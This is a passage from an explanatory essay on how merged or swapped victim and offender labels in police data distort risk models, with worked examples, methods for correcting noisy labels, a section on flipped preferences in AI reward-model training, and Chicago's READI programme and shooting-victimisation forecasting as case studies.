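If group A instead had 2% victims only, 12% offenders only and 2% both, 14% of its people would be offenders rather than 4%. But 16% would still carry the label, and the model would still predict 16%. Nobody could tell from the labels which version of group A was real, however many records they had.

The same problem arises in other areas of statistics. According to *Mean Estimation from Coarse Data* (2026), when categories are too coarse in certain ways, two different averages can produce identical data however large the sample. Zhang, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2019), in *Learning from Indirect Observations*, prove that if maximum likelihood, a standard way of fitting models, would find the truth from direct labels, it will also find it from indirect ones under one extra condition. Different truths must produce different data, and a merged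 label fails that condition.

More detailed inputs don't solve this problem. If the inputs also include each person's age and previous arrests, the model can divide group A into smaller groups and predict the label accurately for each, but each smaller group still has one number and three unknown shares. If the inputs fell into two obvious clusters, say young men with weapons arrests and older men with none, an analyst might guess that one cluster contains the shooters and the other their victims, but the label couldn't confirm it.

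The merged label does cap the share of offenders in each group, at 16% for group A and 10% for group B, so a group with a score of 1% can't have many. Other statistics can narrow the range. Suppose the city knows from another source that the two groups contain 120 offenders in total. B can have no more than 100 of them, so A must have between 20 and 120. That range is still too wide to show which group has more offenders. If the city learned that A has exactly 40, it could subtract them from the 160 labelled people in A and conclude that the other 120 were only victims. It still wouldn't know how many of the 40 were also victims.

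van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, describe the general problem with matrices. A labelling process takes the true share of each category and turns it into the share of each recorded label. They call the process "reconstructible" if some linear calculation can always turn the recorded shares back into the true ones. Merging the roles takes four true shares (victim only, offender only, both, neither) and produces two recorded shares (labelled and unlabelled). No linear calculation can get four independent numbers back from two, so the process isn't reconstructible.

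### Labels that always appear together

Researchers have also studied this problem as learning from sets of candidate labels. In *Learning from Partial Labels*, Cour, Sapp and Taskar (2011) wanted to put names to faces in news photographs and television series. If a caption names Anna and Ben, each face gets the set {Anna, Ben}, and the algorithm has to work out which name is right. A second picture captioned "Anna and Carla" helps, because the face that appears in both is probably Anna's. But if Anna and Ben are only ever named together, the captions can't show which is which.

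In this framework, a person recorded as "party to violence" gets the set of possible labels {victim only, offender only, both}, and everyone else gets {neither}. "Both" has to be a separate category because the theory assumes that exactly one label in each set is correct.

Cour and colleagues measure the difficulty with what they call the ambiguity degree, ε. This is the highest probability, over all inputs and all true labels, that some particular wrong label accompanies the right one. They prove that

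true error ≤ (error visible in the data) / (1 − ε)

where the visible error counts only predictions that fall outside the candidate set. If ε is 0.2 and 4% of predictions fall outside their sets, at most 5% of predictions are wrong. With the merged label, "offender only" is in the set every time the truth is "victim only", so ε is 1 and the formula sets no limit at all. A model that perfectly picked out everyone involved in violence and called them all offenders would have no visible error.

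An algorithm can sometimes learn to separate two labels that always appear together. *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem* (Liu and Dietterich, 2014) shows that an ambiguity degree below 1 is sufficient for learning but not necessary. No amount of data would rule out a classifier that makes real mistakes but never predicts a label outside the candidate sets. Learning can still succeed if every such classifier is excluded in advance.

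Suppose researchers know that no child under five in their data has shot anyone, and they prevent the model from classifying such a child as an offender. A four-year-old with the merged label can then only be classified as a victim. But the researchers supplied the fact that separates the roles, and if they are wrong, they can't detect the mistake from the labels. They have no comparable fact for a 19-year-old.

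Liu and Dietterich prove their results for an algorithm that chooses the classifier with the fewest predictions outside the candidate sets. They also assume that one of the available classifiers is right about everybody. This assumption is reasonable for recognizing faces, since a face belongs to one person, but much less reasonable for forecasting violence, since two men with identical inputs may end up in different roles.

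They also consider data that come in bags, like a photograph with several faces and one list of names. A sufficient condition here is that, for every pair of labels, each has some chance of appearing in a bag without the other. They also assume that each face depends only on whose it is, not on who else is in the picture, and that the classifiers are not too complex. Researchers can check the condition on pairs by counting records. In a database that uses only the label "party to violence", no record lists "victim only" without "offender only".

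These theorems are also limited to choosing one label for each person. In both invented groups, the most likely label for any individual is "neither", and the merged data correctly show this, since 84% of A and 90% of B are unlabelled. A classifier that labelled all 2,000 people "neither" would make the best possible choice for each of them, but it would be useless to a police force that wants to know which group has more offenders. That depends on each group's rate of offending, which the merged label can't provide.

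However, a database doesn't need the exact role in every record. In *Efficient Algorithms for Learning from Coarse Labels*, Fotakis, Kontonis and colleagues (2021) study datasets in which some labels are detailed and others broad, as when one annotator labels a picture "husky" and another just "dog". They call labelling information preserving if it keeps at least some fixed fraction, α, of the difference between any two possible populations. The two versions of group A differ by 10 percentage points, because 10% of people move from "victim only" to "offender only". With the merged label the difference disappears, so α is 0. If a randomly chosen half of the records gave the exact role, 5 points would remain, and α would be a half.

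Fotakis and colleagues prove that, for any α above 0, a standard algorithm can learn from the mixture essentially anything it could learn from detailed labels, given more data. The number of records their method needs grows in proportion to 1/α². But they assume that the detailed records are a random sample. If officers gave the exact role only when it was obvious, the detailed records would be unrepresentative, and the guarantee wouldn't apply.

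### When officers swap the roles

Swapped roles call for a different calculation. Let r be the true share of perpetrators in a group. Let a be the share of non-perpetrators whom officers record as perpetrators, and b the share of perpetrators whom they fail to record. The officers correctly record a share (1 − b) of the perpetrators and wrongly record a share a of everyone else, so

observed rate = (1 − b) × r + a × (1 − r) = a + (1 − a − b) × r

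*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves a version of this formula in which a and b can differ from person to person. A well-fitted model predicts the observed rate for the same reason it predicts the rate of a merged label.

Suppose officers miss a fifth of perpetrators in each of two groups, C and D (b = 0.2). They wrongly record 2% of non-perpetrators as perpetrators in C and 10% in D, where many people speak little English.

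| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True perpetrators | 100 (10%) | 50 (5%) |
| Perpetrators recorded correctly | 80 | 40 |
| Non-perpetrators recorded as perpetrators | 18 | 95 |
| **All recorded perpetrators (the model's score)** | **98 (9.8%)** | **135 (13.5%)** |

D has half as many perpetrators as C but gets the higher score. A 10% error rate among the 950 people in D who are not perpetrators produces 95 false labels, nearly twice the number of actual perpetrators, which is 50. Small values of a matter a great deal when the true rate is low, as it is for serious violence.

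The share of perpetrator records that are wrong differs from a. In group C, 18 of the 98 recorded perpetrators (18%) were not perpetrators, and in D, 95 of 135 (70%) were not. The Australian estimates that between about 12% and 58% of women named as respondents were really victims are also shares of records that are wrong. Calculating a for the formula from these estimates also requires knowing how many non-perpetrators the police dealt with.

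### When do the errors leave the order intact?

If officers had made the same errors in both groups, with a at 0.02 and b at 0.2, the observed rates would have been 9.8% for C and 5.9% for D. The gap would be smaller than the real one but in the right direction. This holds for any constant error rates as long as a and b add up to less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the observed rate equals a regardless of the true rate, so the records can't show which group's rate is higher. If they add up to more than 1, the group with the higher true rate has the lower observed rate.

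Menon and colleagues also prove that the order can stay the same despite some errors that vary. Roughly, this holds if officers make the most errors on the people whose true probability is closest to 50%, and fewer as cases get clearer in either direction. The result also needs a technical condition on the gap between the two error rates. This pattern seems to fit an officer who struggles with confusing fights and gets the obvious ones right, but it doesn't fit the errors in Victoria, where a victim could be recorded as the perpetrator because they were drunk, distressed or unable to speak English, even when the case wasn't otherwise close.

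Another of their results is that the records still correctly show who is more likely than not to be a perpetrator if the two error rates are equal for any given person and always below 50%, even if they are higher for some people than for others. But a police force looking for rare violence will use a much lower threshold, perhaps 10%, and the result doesn't hold there. If officers make errors about sober people 2% of the time, a sober person with a true probability of 10% has an observed rate of 11.6%. If they make errors about drunk people 20% of the time, a drunk person with a true probability of zero has an observed rate of 20%, which is over the threshold even though that person posed no risk.

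A model can also learn the officers' mistake as a general rule. Suppose there are 100 incidents in which one partner is calm and the other distressed, and the calm partner is the attacker in 70 of them. Officers wrongly name the distressed partner as the attacker in 40 of those 70. In the other 30, the distressed partner is the attacker, and officers correctly name them in 20, so they name the distressed partner 60 times in total. A model trained on these labels, with demeanour as its only input, will give the distressed partner a 60% chance of being the perpetrator, when the true figure is 30%. If its developers test it on other incidents that the same officers recorded, it will look accurate.

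Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, show the same thing for linear regression. When the errors in a label are correlated with an input, the errors in the predictions generally are too. Their main example is diabetes, where the label errors are false negatives instead of false positives. They assume that people without health insurance need worse symptoms before a doctor diagnoses them, so a model trained on diagnoses will underestimate their risk. In the formula, a would be zero and b would be higher for the uninsured. Police records could have this problem too, for instance if victims in one community rarely report their attackers.

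Error rates can differ widely between groups in real data. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, re-examined a well-known audit of a tool that predicted the cost of patients' care as a proxy for their medical need. Among patients without high need, the proxy wrongly marked 37% as needy if they were outside a programme of extra care and 64% if they were enrolled in it. The rate of missed need was 39% outside the programme and 13% within it. The rates probably differed because enrolled patients saw doctors more often, which cost money whether or not they were very ill.

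With those error rates, if 20% of patients in both groups truly had high need, the observed rates would be about 42% outside the programme and 69% inside it. Here, the decision to enrol someone may itself have changed the errors in that person's later records, much as extra police attention to high scorers could have done in Chicago.

### Why more data doesn't help

A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't bring the estimate closer to the offending rate of 4%. With 1,000 people in group A, the share who carry the merged label would typically be within about 2.3 percentage points of 16%. With a million people, it would be within 0.07 points.

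More data can make the ranking more likely to be wrong and researchers more confident in it. If they sampled only 100 people each from C and D, there would be about a one in five chance that C showed more recorded perpetrators, which is the right order. With 1,000 from each, that chance would fall to about one in 200.

There is one important difference between the two problems. With swapped roles, anyone who knows a and b can work backwards from the observed rate. For group D that gives

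(0.135 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.2) = 0.05

which is the true 5%. (van Rooyen and Williamson would call this process reconstructible.) Knowing that a merged label is perfectly accurate doesn't help in the same way, because the missing information was never in it. But the records don't contain a and b either. An observed rate of 13.5% fits a true rate of 5% with the errors in the table, a true rate of 13.5% with no errors, or a true rate of zero if officers wrongly record 13.5% of innocent people. Methods for correcting noisy labels have to get the error rates from somewhere else or make assumptions that pin them down.

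Collecting more facts about each person can also backfire, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) show in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. They compare two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably offended less, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, that person will probably offend less in future too, but is still more likely to be arrested again. A model trained to predict arrests will therefore use the neighbourhood to raise the score of the person who is less likely to offend.

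They prove that, for a broad class of models, adding an input worsens predictions of the true outcome if, after accounting for the other inputs, it is associated with more of the proxy but less of the true outcome. Membership of group A is such an input because it is associated with more merged labels and less offending. If the label errors are random and unrelated to the inputs, the usual advice holds and extra inputs do no harm.

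Zanger-Tishler and colleagues could only simulate true offending in their criminal justice example, because nobody observes it. Their medical example used a synthetic dataset, built to resemble real patient records, that included a measure of the true outcome. They trained two models to predict the cost of care, one with 150 inputs and one with 128, which left out past costs and demographic details. They then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases a year later. The model with fewer inputs found more of these patients, however many places they assumed the care programme had.

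## Can methods for noisy labels repair the error?

Researchers can correct for swapped roles if they know how often officers make each kind of mistake with each kind of person. They have to get that information from outside the police records. A merged label is harder to repair because it may contain no mistakes. To separate the victims from the offenders, someone has to find out what at least some of them did.

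### Correcting for known error rates

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, adjust the loss, which is the measure of error that training tries to minimise. As before, let a be the share of non-perpetrators whom officers record as perpetrators, and b the share of perpetrators they miss. For someone recorded as a perpetrator, the corrected loss is

[(1 − a) × (loss if a perpetrator) − b × (loss if not)] / (1 − a − b)

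For everyone else, a and b are swapped, and so are the two losses. If a and b add up to less than 1, the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss that the true labels would have given.

In group D of the earlier example, a is 0.1 and b is 0.2. The correction counts each of the 135 recorded perpetrators as 0.9/0.7 of a perpetrator and subtracts 0.1/0.7 for each of the other 865 people:

135 × 0.9/0.7 − 865 × 0.1/0.7 = 50

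That is the true number, but the correction doesn't show which of the 135 records are wrong. It also needs more data as a + b approaches 1. In one test on synthetic data, Natarajan and colleagues' methods were over 88% accurate with 40% of the labels corrupted.

The proof uses one a and one b for everybody, but officers wrongly recorded 2% of non-perpetrators in group C and 10% in group D. Suppose an analyst knows only the average across the two groups, which is 6.1%. The corrected rates are then

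C: (0.098 − 0.061) / (1 − 0.061 − 0.2) ≈ 5%

D: (0.135 − 0.061) / (1 − 0.061 − 0.2) ≈ 10%

The true rates are 10% for C and 5% for D. The corrected total of 150 perpetrators is right, so an analyst who checked only the total would think the correction had worked.

The formula can also handle a merged label if the analyst treats everyone who was only a victim as a false "offender". In group A, 120 of the 960 non-offenders carry the label, so a is 12.5% and b is zero. The correction gives (0.16 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125) = 4%, which is right. But a is now the share of non-offenders who have been victims, not a measure of officers' mistakes, and an analyst who knew that share would already have the information missing from the label.

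### Estimating the error rates from the data

Many methods estimate the error rates using anchor points, which *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) defines as cases that almost certainly belong to a known class. They estimate a as the share of people whom officers recorded as perpetrators among those who almost certainly are not, and b as the share whom officers did not record as perpetrators among those who almost certainly are.

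People who are certain to be perpetrators are hard to find in advance. *Beyond Images* (2022) points out that anchor points are scarce when the inputs are only weakly informative. In the UK homicide study, for example, about four in five of the men the model flagged had no conviction for serious violence in the following nine years. Suppose 30% of the riskiest people anyone can identify in group D are perpetrators. Officers would record 31% of those people as perpetrators. An analyst who assumed that all of those people were perpetrators would conclude that officers miss 69% of perpetrators, and would "correct" D's rate to 17% instead of 5%.

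Certain non-perpetrators are easier to find, but they may be the wrong people to learn from. Officers who never record a four-year-old as the attacker may still do so with a drunk woman covered in bruises. If error rates vary from case to case, noisy labels alone can't reveal them without further assumptions, according to *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?*

Labelling each case more than once can help. *InstanT* (2023) proves that two independent noisy labels per case are not enough to identify error rates that vary with the case, but three are. Two reviewers provide two useful numbers, how often each names a perpetrator and how often both do, but there are three unknowns, the error rates a and b and the true rate. A third reviewer provides the third number needed.

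The reviewers must make their mistakes independently, however. In Victoria, child protection workers and The Orange Door receive the police report, so when three agencies name the same woman as the perpetrator, that may reflect one officer's mistake. If the label merges victims and perpetrators, three independent reviewers could all correctly enter "party to violence" without recording which she was.

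### Looking for suspicious records

In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) try to find individual records with wrong labels. They train a model on the recorded labels, then use it to predict the labels of records it hasn't seen. Each label's threshold is the model's average confidence in that label across the records that carry it. For each record, they choose the most probable label among those that reach their thresholds. If it differs from the recorded label, they treat the record as a probable error. They then remove the probable errors and train again. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, they estimated that 645 images of missiles carried the broader label "projectile".

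These methods assume that every record has one true label, and that the chance of an error depends only on that label. This is reasonable for pictures of leopards, which people mistake for jaguars more often than for bathtubs, but much less so for records made by officers who tend to blame whichever partner is distressed, because the chance of an error then also depends on who was distressed.

In the earlier example of 100 incidents, officers named the distressed partner as the attacker 60 times, and 40 of those records were wrong. They named the calm partner 40 times, and 10 of those were wrong. A model that uses only demeanour gives the distressed partner a 60% chance of being the attacker in every incident. Confident learning would therefore flag all 40 records that name the calm partner, although 30 of them are correct. Removing them would raise the share of wrong records from 50% to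 67%.

A model that also had data on injuries and the couple's history might do better. But *AQuA* (2023), a benchmark of tools for assessing label quality, warns that some methods can mistake unusual records for wrong ones. If officers rarely believe victims who speak little English, the few records where they did could look like errors.

Confident learning is better suited to isolated mistakes, such as an officer ticking the wrong box. If a single label covers both victims and perpetrators and is applied accurately, there are no label errors for the method to find.

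### Modelling how the record came about

Mikhaeil and colleagues propose hierarchical models for proxy outcomes. One part of each model describes how the true outcome depends on a person's circumstances, and another describes how the true outcome leads to a record. Where the data can't determine a number, the researchers supply a range of plausible values, called a prior.

For diabetes, they used a published estimate that 29% of American diabetics without health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of insured diabetics. If doctors had diagnosed 10% of the people in each group, these figures would imply true rates of about 14% and 12%. Their model was more elaborate but used the same information. Its predictions closely matched those of a model trained on the true outcomes, which were available because the survey had also measured people's blood sugar.

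This approach suits swapped roles because a and b can vary with factors such as language and drunkenness. The diabetes model assumes that nobody is wrongly diagnosed, so a police version would also have to allow for false positives, which Mikhaeil and colleagues say is possible. The harder problem is that police have no equivalent of a blood test to establish who started a fight. Mikhaeil and colleagues argue that the true crime rate cannot be known, and that predictions of it therefore always depend on untestable assumptions.

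If a label merges victims with perpetrators, the researchers would need a prior for the share of labelled people who were only victims. They could never use the records to correct a bad guess, so their estimate would largely reflect that prior.

### Trying a range of assumptions

When nobody knows the error rates, researchers can do a sensitivity analysis, in which they repeat the calculation with different plausible rates and see whether the conclusion changes. The table does this for group D, keeping b at 20%. Group C's true rate is 10%.

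| Assumed share of D's non-perpetrators recorded as perpetrators | Corrected rate for D | Compared with C |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.9% | Higher |
| 2% | 14.7% | Higher |
| 6% | 10.1% | About the same |
| 10% (the truth) | 5.0% | Lower |
| 13.5% | 0% | Lower |
| 15% | −2.3% | Impossible |

A researcher who wants to know which group has more perpetrators therefore only needs to know whether the error rate is above about 6%. b matters much less. If a is 10%, changing b in group D from zero to 40% raises the corrected rate only from 3.9% to 7%, so D stays below C.

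Sometimes the evidence is too imprecise to show which group has the higher true rate. Suppose we knew only that between 12% and 58% of group D's perpetrator records were wrong, which is the range of the Australian estimates for women named as respondents. D's true rate could then be anywhere from about 7% to 15%, and we couldn't rank the two groups.

### Should past victimhood be left out?

Another option is to remove the inputs that do the most damage. According to a theorem by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, researchers should drop an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is correlated with the recorded label and the true outcome in opposite directions. When they simulated offending for 25,918 felony arrests in an American county, whether including the neighbourhood of the arrest helped or hurt depended on the relationship they assumed between neighbourhood and offending.

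A model trained on a merged label might use past victimhood as an input. People who have been victims before are probably more likely to be victims again, and so to receive the label. If they also offend less than other people of the same age with the same number of arrests, the researchers should drop past victimhood from the model.

But past victimhood may truly predict offending, in which case the condition isn't met and the theorem gives no reason to drop the input. In the British twin study, victims were much more likely than non-victims to have offended, but in the Dutch police data the correlation between past victimhood and a later suspect record was close to zero. Neither comparison held the other inputs constant, as the theorem requires.

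Dropping the input can still help when the condition isn't met. Imagine people with identical arrest records, a fifth of whom are past victims. Of the past victims, 30% later get the merged label and 5% offend. Of the others, 10% get the label and 4% offend. A model that uses past victimhood will predict 30% and 10%, while a model without it will predict 14% for everyone. Both models miss the true offending rates by 9.8 percentage points on average, but the first is off by 25 points for past victims, while the second is never off by more than 10. The second therefore has a lower squared error, the measure the theorem uses. However, only the first model correctly ranks past victims as more likely to offend. An agency that wants to avoid large errors in its probability estimates should prefer the second model, and one that only ranks people might prefer the first.

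Mikhaeil and colleagues argue that researchers who know enough about the errors should keep the input and model its effect on the record. In their simulation of crime and arrests, this gave better predictions than an ordinary regression with or without the neighbourhood as an input. Those results relied on priors centred on the true values, which real researchers wouldn't know.

### Checking a small number of records

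Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest finding out the true outcome for a smaller group if doing so for everyone is too expensive. Even if the group is too small to train a model, its data can show which inputs improve predictions of the true outcome and supply the missing error rates.

Suppose two large populations have the same proportions as groups C and D. In each, an auditor picks 100 recorded perpetrators and 100 other people at random and investigates them thoroughly. In D, about 30 of the first 100 and one of the second 100 will turn out to be perpetrators. Weighting these by the share of the population in each category gives

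0.135 × 0.30 + 0.865 × 0.01 ≈ 5%

with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The large set of cheap records still helps, because 200 checks on people picked at random from the whole population would have a margin of about 3 points. The 400 checks would put C and D in the right order more than 99% of the time. A million unchecked records would almost certainly put them in the wrong order.

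This also works for a merged label, and needs even fewer checks, because everyone without the label is known to be neither a victim nor an offender. If the auditor investigated 50 labelled people in each group, the estimated offending rates would be about 4% for group A, give or take 2 points, and about 8% for group B, give or take 1 point. This is the most direct repair short of changing the label, because it supplies the roles the label leaves out.

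The auditor has to choose the records at random, since the easy cases aren't representative. The auditor also needs evidence from outside the police file, because a file that contains only the abuser's story will seem to confirm that story. Some cases may stay unresolved even then, like the many reports that Victoria Police classed as "borderline".

### Noisy preferences in AI training

AI developers face the same kind of problem when an annotator compares two answers and the worse one is recorded as better, which researchers call a flipped preference. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers randomly swapped some of the labels before training reward models. Swapping about 16% of them halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers for a small model, and halving it for a larger model took 33%. When half of the labels were swapped, they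 held no information about preferences, but the scores still partly followed the length of the answers.

Early remedies used the same idea as Natarajan and colleagues. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A robust version from 2024 assumes that every comparison has the same probability ε of being flipped. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss as

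[(1 − ε) × (loss as recorded) − ε × (loss with the answers swapped)] / (1 − 2ε)

This is the earlier correction with both a and b equal to ε. The guide suggests that a flip rate of 5% to 20% covers most real data. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 20% to 40%, so developers can't look up the right value.

Wang and colleagues' own method needs only an upper limit on the flip rate, which must be below 50%. They randomly flipped 40% of the labels in a dataset of summaries, then used reward models to pick the best of 20 answers from a language model. With their method, the chosen answer beat the language model's ordinary answer 77.5% of the time, compared with 69.1% for a standard reward model. Their theory also covers flip rates that vary with the content, as long as the rate is below 50% for every kind of comparison.

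That excludes the worst systematic errors. Suppose annotators pick a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one 57% of the time, which is about how often the officers in the earlier example blamed the distressed partner when the calm one was the attacker. With an assumed flip rate of 40%, the correction turns 57% into

(0.57 − 0.4) / (1 − 2 × 0.4) = 85%

so the model becomes much more confident in the wrong answer.

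*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does not assume a fixed rate of flipped labels. Its method estimates a flip probability for each comparison from the length of the answers, how predictable the text is and how far apart the model scores them. If the probability is above 50%, training can reverse the recorded preference. When the researchers flipped 40% of one dataset's labels according to these features, a small model trained this way picked the truly preferred answer 71% of the time, compared with 54% for the best rival method. With no added flips, the difference was only 73% to 71%, and the model's written answers were no better than ordinary DPO's.

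In this method, the flip probability depends on how much two answers differ in length, but not on which one is longer. It can so represent annotators who get careless with long answers, but not those who favour the longer answer and go wrong only when the shorter one is better. Officers who side with the calmer partner make this second kind of error.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests a systematic bias by selectively flipping labels to make shorter answers look better. Its method, GAPO, kept more of its accuracy than rival methods. GAPO gives less weight to comparisons where a small change to the model would make a large difference to the result. It doesn't model the bias itself, so its success with a deliberately added bias may not carry over to one that runs through all of the annotators' choices.

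*RE-PO* (2025) is closer to confident learning and gives each recorded preference a probability of being right. In one example, the answer had to be a single number from 1 to 14. The response marked as better gave the correct number, 13, then added a long stretch of irrelevant and partly false text. The method gave that label about a 4% probability of being right. This result is sensible, but it depends on the model detecting the annotator's mistake, which is unlikely if the model has learned the same mistake from thousands of other comparisons.

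Some systematic errors are fairly harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trains reward models on graded ratings, found almost no loss of accuracy when the ratings were systematically shifted, but clear losses when some were replaced at random. If every annotator is equally generous, the better answer still gets the higher rating. The result doesn't cover annotators who are generous only to confident answers.

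### When disagreement isn't an error

All of these corrections assume that there is a right label to recover. Chew and colleagues, who treat human labelling as measurement, tested that assumption on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their choices. Two months later, the same annotators judged all the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them.

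Chew and colleagues found that the odds of an error were about nine times higher for ambiguous pairs when they counted any departure from the consensus as an error. When they counted an error only if an annotator later rejected their own label, ambiguity no longer made errors more likely, and most of the variation then came from lasting differences between the annotators. They concluded that much of the disagreement reflected consistent differences in interpretation, but the study had only four annotators and one task.

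With preference data, a method could therefore "correct" a minority's considered view as though it were a slip. Chew and colleagues recommend collecting repeated judgements, having several annotators label the same items and recording information about the annotators. These steps would help developers distinguish slips from settled differences of opinion. They wouldn't expose a mistake that all the annotators share, because the consensus would be wrong too. If three out of four annotators prefer a confident false answer, a method that relies on consensus would treat the fourth annotator's correct choice as the error.

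## When is one label for both roles defensible, and what should replace it otherwise?

One label for victims and offenders is defensible when whoever uses it would treat both the same way. A jobs programme in Chicago came close to meeting this condition, but the city's police did not, because they used one score both to offer help and to seek tougher prosecution.

### The best case for a merged label

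READI Chicago offered men at high risk of gun violence 18 months of paid work, along with cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change habits of thought. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that found some of the men by using police data to predict who would be involved in gun violence in the next 18 months "as a victim or an arrestee". Outreach workers suggested other men, and a smaller number were leaving jail or on parole.

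For this purpose there was little reason to separate the roles. Before referral, 35% of the men had survived a shooting and the police had arrested 98%, more than 17 times on average. The programme addressed things that can lead a man into either role, such as illegal work, revenge for an insult or a misjudgement during an argument. Who becomes the victim in a gunfight may depend on who aims better. The men could decline the offer, and a man who would never have been involved in a shooting still got a job if he accepted. The organisers didn't share the names with the police.

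The researchers randomly assigned 2,456 men to an offer or a control group. The control group had 11.4 shooting and homicide victimisations per 100 men over 20 months, 54 times the rate for Chicagoans in general, so the referrals had found men in real danger. Of the men who got an offer, 55% turned up for at least a day.

| Outcome over 20 months | Estimated change for men who took part | Adjusted p-value |
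|---|---|---|
| Arrests for shootings and homicides | 64% fewer | 0.15 |
| Shooting and homicide victimisations | 18% fewer | 0.7 |
| Arrests for other serious violence | 13% more | 0.7 |

(A p-value of 0.15 means that a programme with no effect would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time.) The study's main measure averaged the three outcomes and showed no significant effect. Bhatt and colleagues had expected all three outcomes to move in the same direction, but they didn't. If the programme did reduce shootings by participants, the average partly hid that reduction. So even when one label is good enough for deciding whom to invite, evaluators should count victims and offenders separately.

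Victims and perpetrators sometimes need different help. READI took only men, partly because the most common forms of lethal violence among women have different causes and would probably need a different programme. Putting a woman in the same therapy group as her abusive partner could endanger her. Even among the men in READI, outreach workers sometimes had to negotiate truces before members of rival groups could work together, and who shot whom matters a good deal in such negotiations.

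### Predicting only who will be shot

Some of the same researchers then built a closely related model that predicted only victimization. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, predicted who would appear in Chicago police records as injured or killed by gunfire in the next 18 months.

The researchers used records of 643,975 people from 1999 to 2019. The model scored only people with at least one arrest or two recorded victimisations in the previous 50 months. It had 1,411 inputs, including age, past arrests, past victimisation and the histories of people involved in the same incidents. It combined many small decision trees, each built to reduce the errors of those before it. They trained it on earlier periods and tested it on the 18 months from April 2018, just as an agency using it would have to predict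 later events from earlier records.

Of the 500 people with the highest scores, 83 (16.6%) were shot in that time, compared with 0.9% of all 327,181 people with a score. Among the top 4,244, the figure was 11.5%. The researchers chose that cut-off to match the number of people shot in the city during the period. A third of those victims had no score because they had had too little recent contact with the police, and most of the others had low scores.

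Heller and colleagues chose victimisation mainly because the police record it well. In the early 2010s, fewer than 10% of Chicago's non-fatal shootings led to an arrest, and fewer than half of its homicides did. A model trained on shooting arrests would partly predict whom the police decide to investigate, and nobody could measure the resulting bias, because nobody has a list of the true shooters. Gunshot wounds are much harder to miss, because most victims need medical care and healthcare providers in Illinois must report firearm injuries. The predictions matched the actual rates for Black, white and Hispanic people fairly well, though they were somewhat too high for the Hispanic people with the highest scores. READI's "victim or arrestee" target included arrests, so it had some of the bias that Heller and colleagues avoided.

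They want agencies to use the scores for social services and not for policing. About five in six of the top 500 were not shot. Giving one of those people a place on a programme means somebody else misses out, but it is unlikely to harm the recipient, whereas repeated police stops would take away some of his liberty for nothing. Proactive policing usually aims to restrain future offenders, and the study offers no evidence that forecasting victims identifies these offenders better than existing police methods do.

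However, an appendix to the study reports how many high scorers the police later arrested for a shooting, and that figure gives defenders of the merged label some support.

| Outcome within 18 months | Everyone with a score | Top 500 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot | 0.86% | 16.6% | 19 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 0.18% | 6.4% | 35 |

A model trained only to find victims thus selected people whose rate of shooting arrests was elevated even more than their rate of being shot. Choosing a cleaner target didn't produce a list of people who were only victims. The arrest figures are hard to interpret, for the same reasons arrests were a poor target, but they fit the view that victims and perpetrators are hard to tell apart in advance.

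The cleaner target gives the number a clear meaning. A man near the top of the list has about a one in six chance of being shot, which is a good reason to offer him help whatever he has done. Only 32 of the 500 people on the same list were later arrested for a shooting, which doesn't justify treating all of them as future shooters.

The study also estimates that such help would save about $95 million, or $190,900 per person, if it halved the risk for the top 500, assuming social costs of about $2.3 million per gunshot injury. That is an upper limit for a programme that halves the risk, but READI's estimated fall in victimisation was 18% and could easily have been chance. Among men referred by outreach workers, the estimated fall was 45% (adjusted p = 0.06).

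### Matching the target to the action

The value of an action can depend on the role of the person who receives it. Suppose it is worth v for someone who is only a victim, o for someone who is only an offender, w for someone who is both and n for someone who is neither. For people with inputs x, its average value is

P(victim only | x) × v + P(offender only | x) × o + P(both | x) × w + P(neither | x) × n

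If v, o and w are equal, the first three probabilities can be added together to give the merged score, and nobody needs to know the roles. If v, o and w differ, the right decision can differ between two groups with the same merged score.

In the invented groups used earlier, 16% of group A were involved in violence but only 4% offended, while in group B 10% were involved and 8% offended. Suppose a place on a support programme is worth 10 points for anyone involved in violence and takes half a point of resources to provide. Close surveillance of an offender is worth 10 points, but surveillance of anyone else does half a point of harm.

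| Average value per person | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.16 × 10 − 0.5 = 1.1 | 0.10 × 10 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Surveillance | 0.04 × 10 − 0.96 × 0.5 = −0.08 | 0.08 × 10 − 0.92 × 0.5 = 0.34 |

The merged score ranks A first, even though surveillance there does more harm than good. The point values are arbitrary, but whatever they are, a model should be trained to predict what makes the action worth taking. An agency can test a merged label by asking whether it would act differently if it knew a person's role. It should also ask whether anyone else who will receive the score would act differently.

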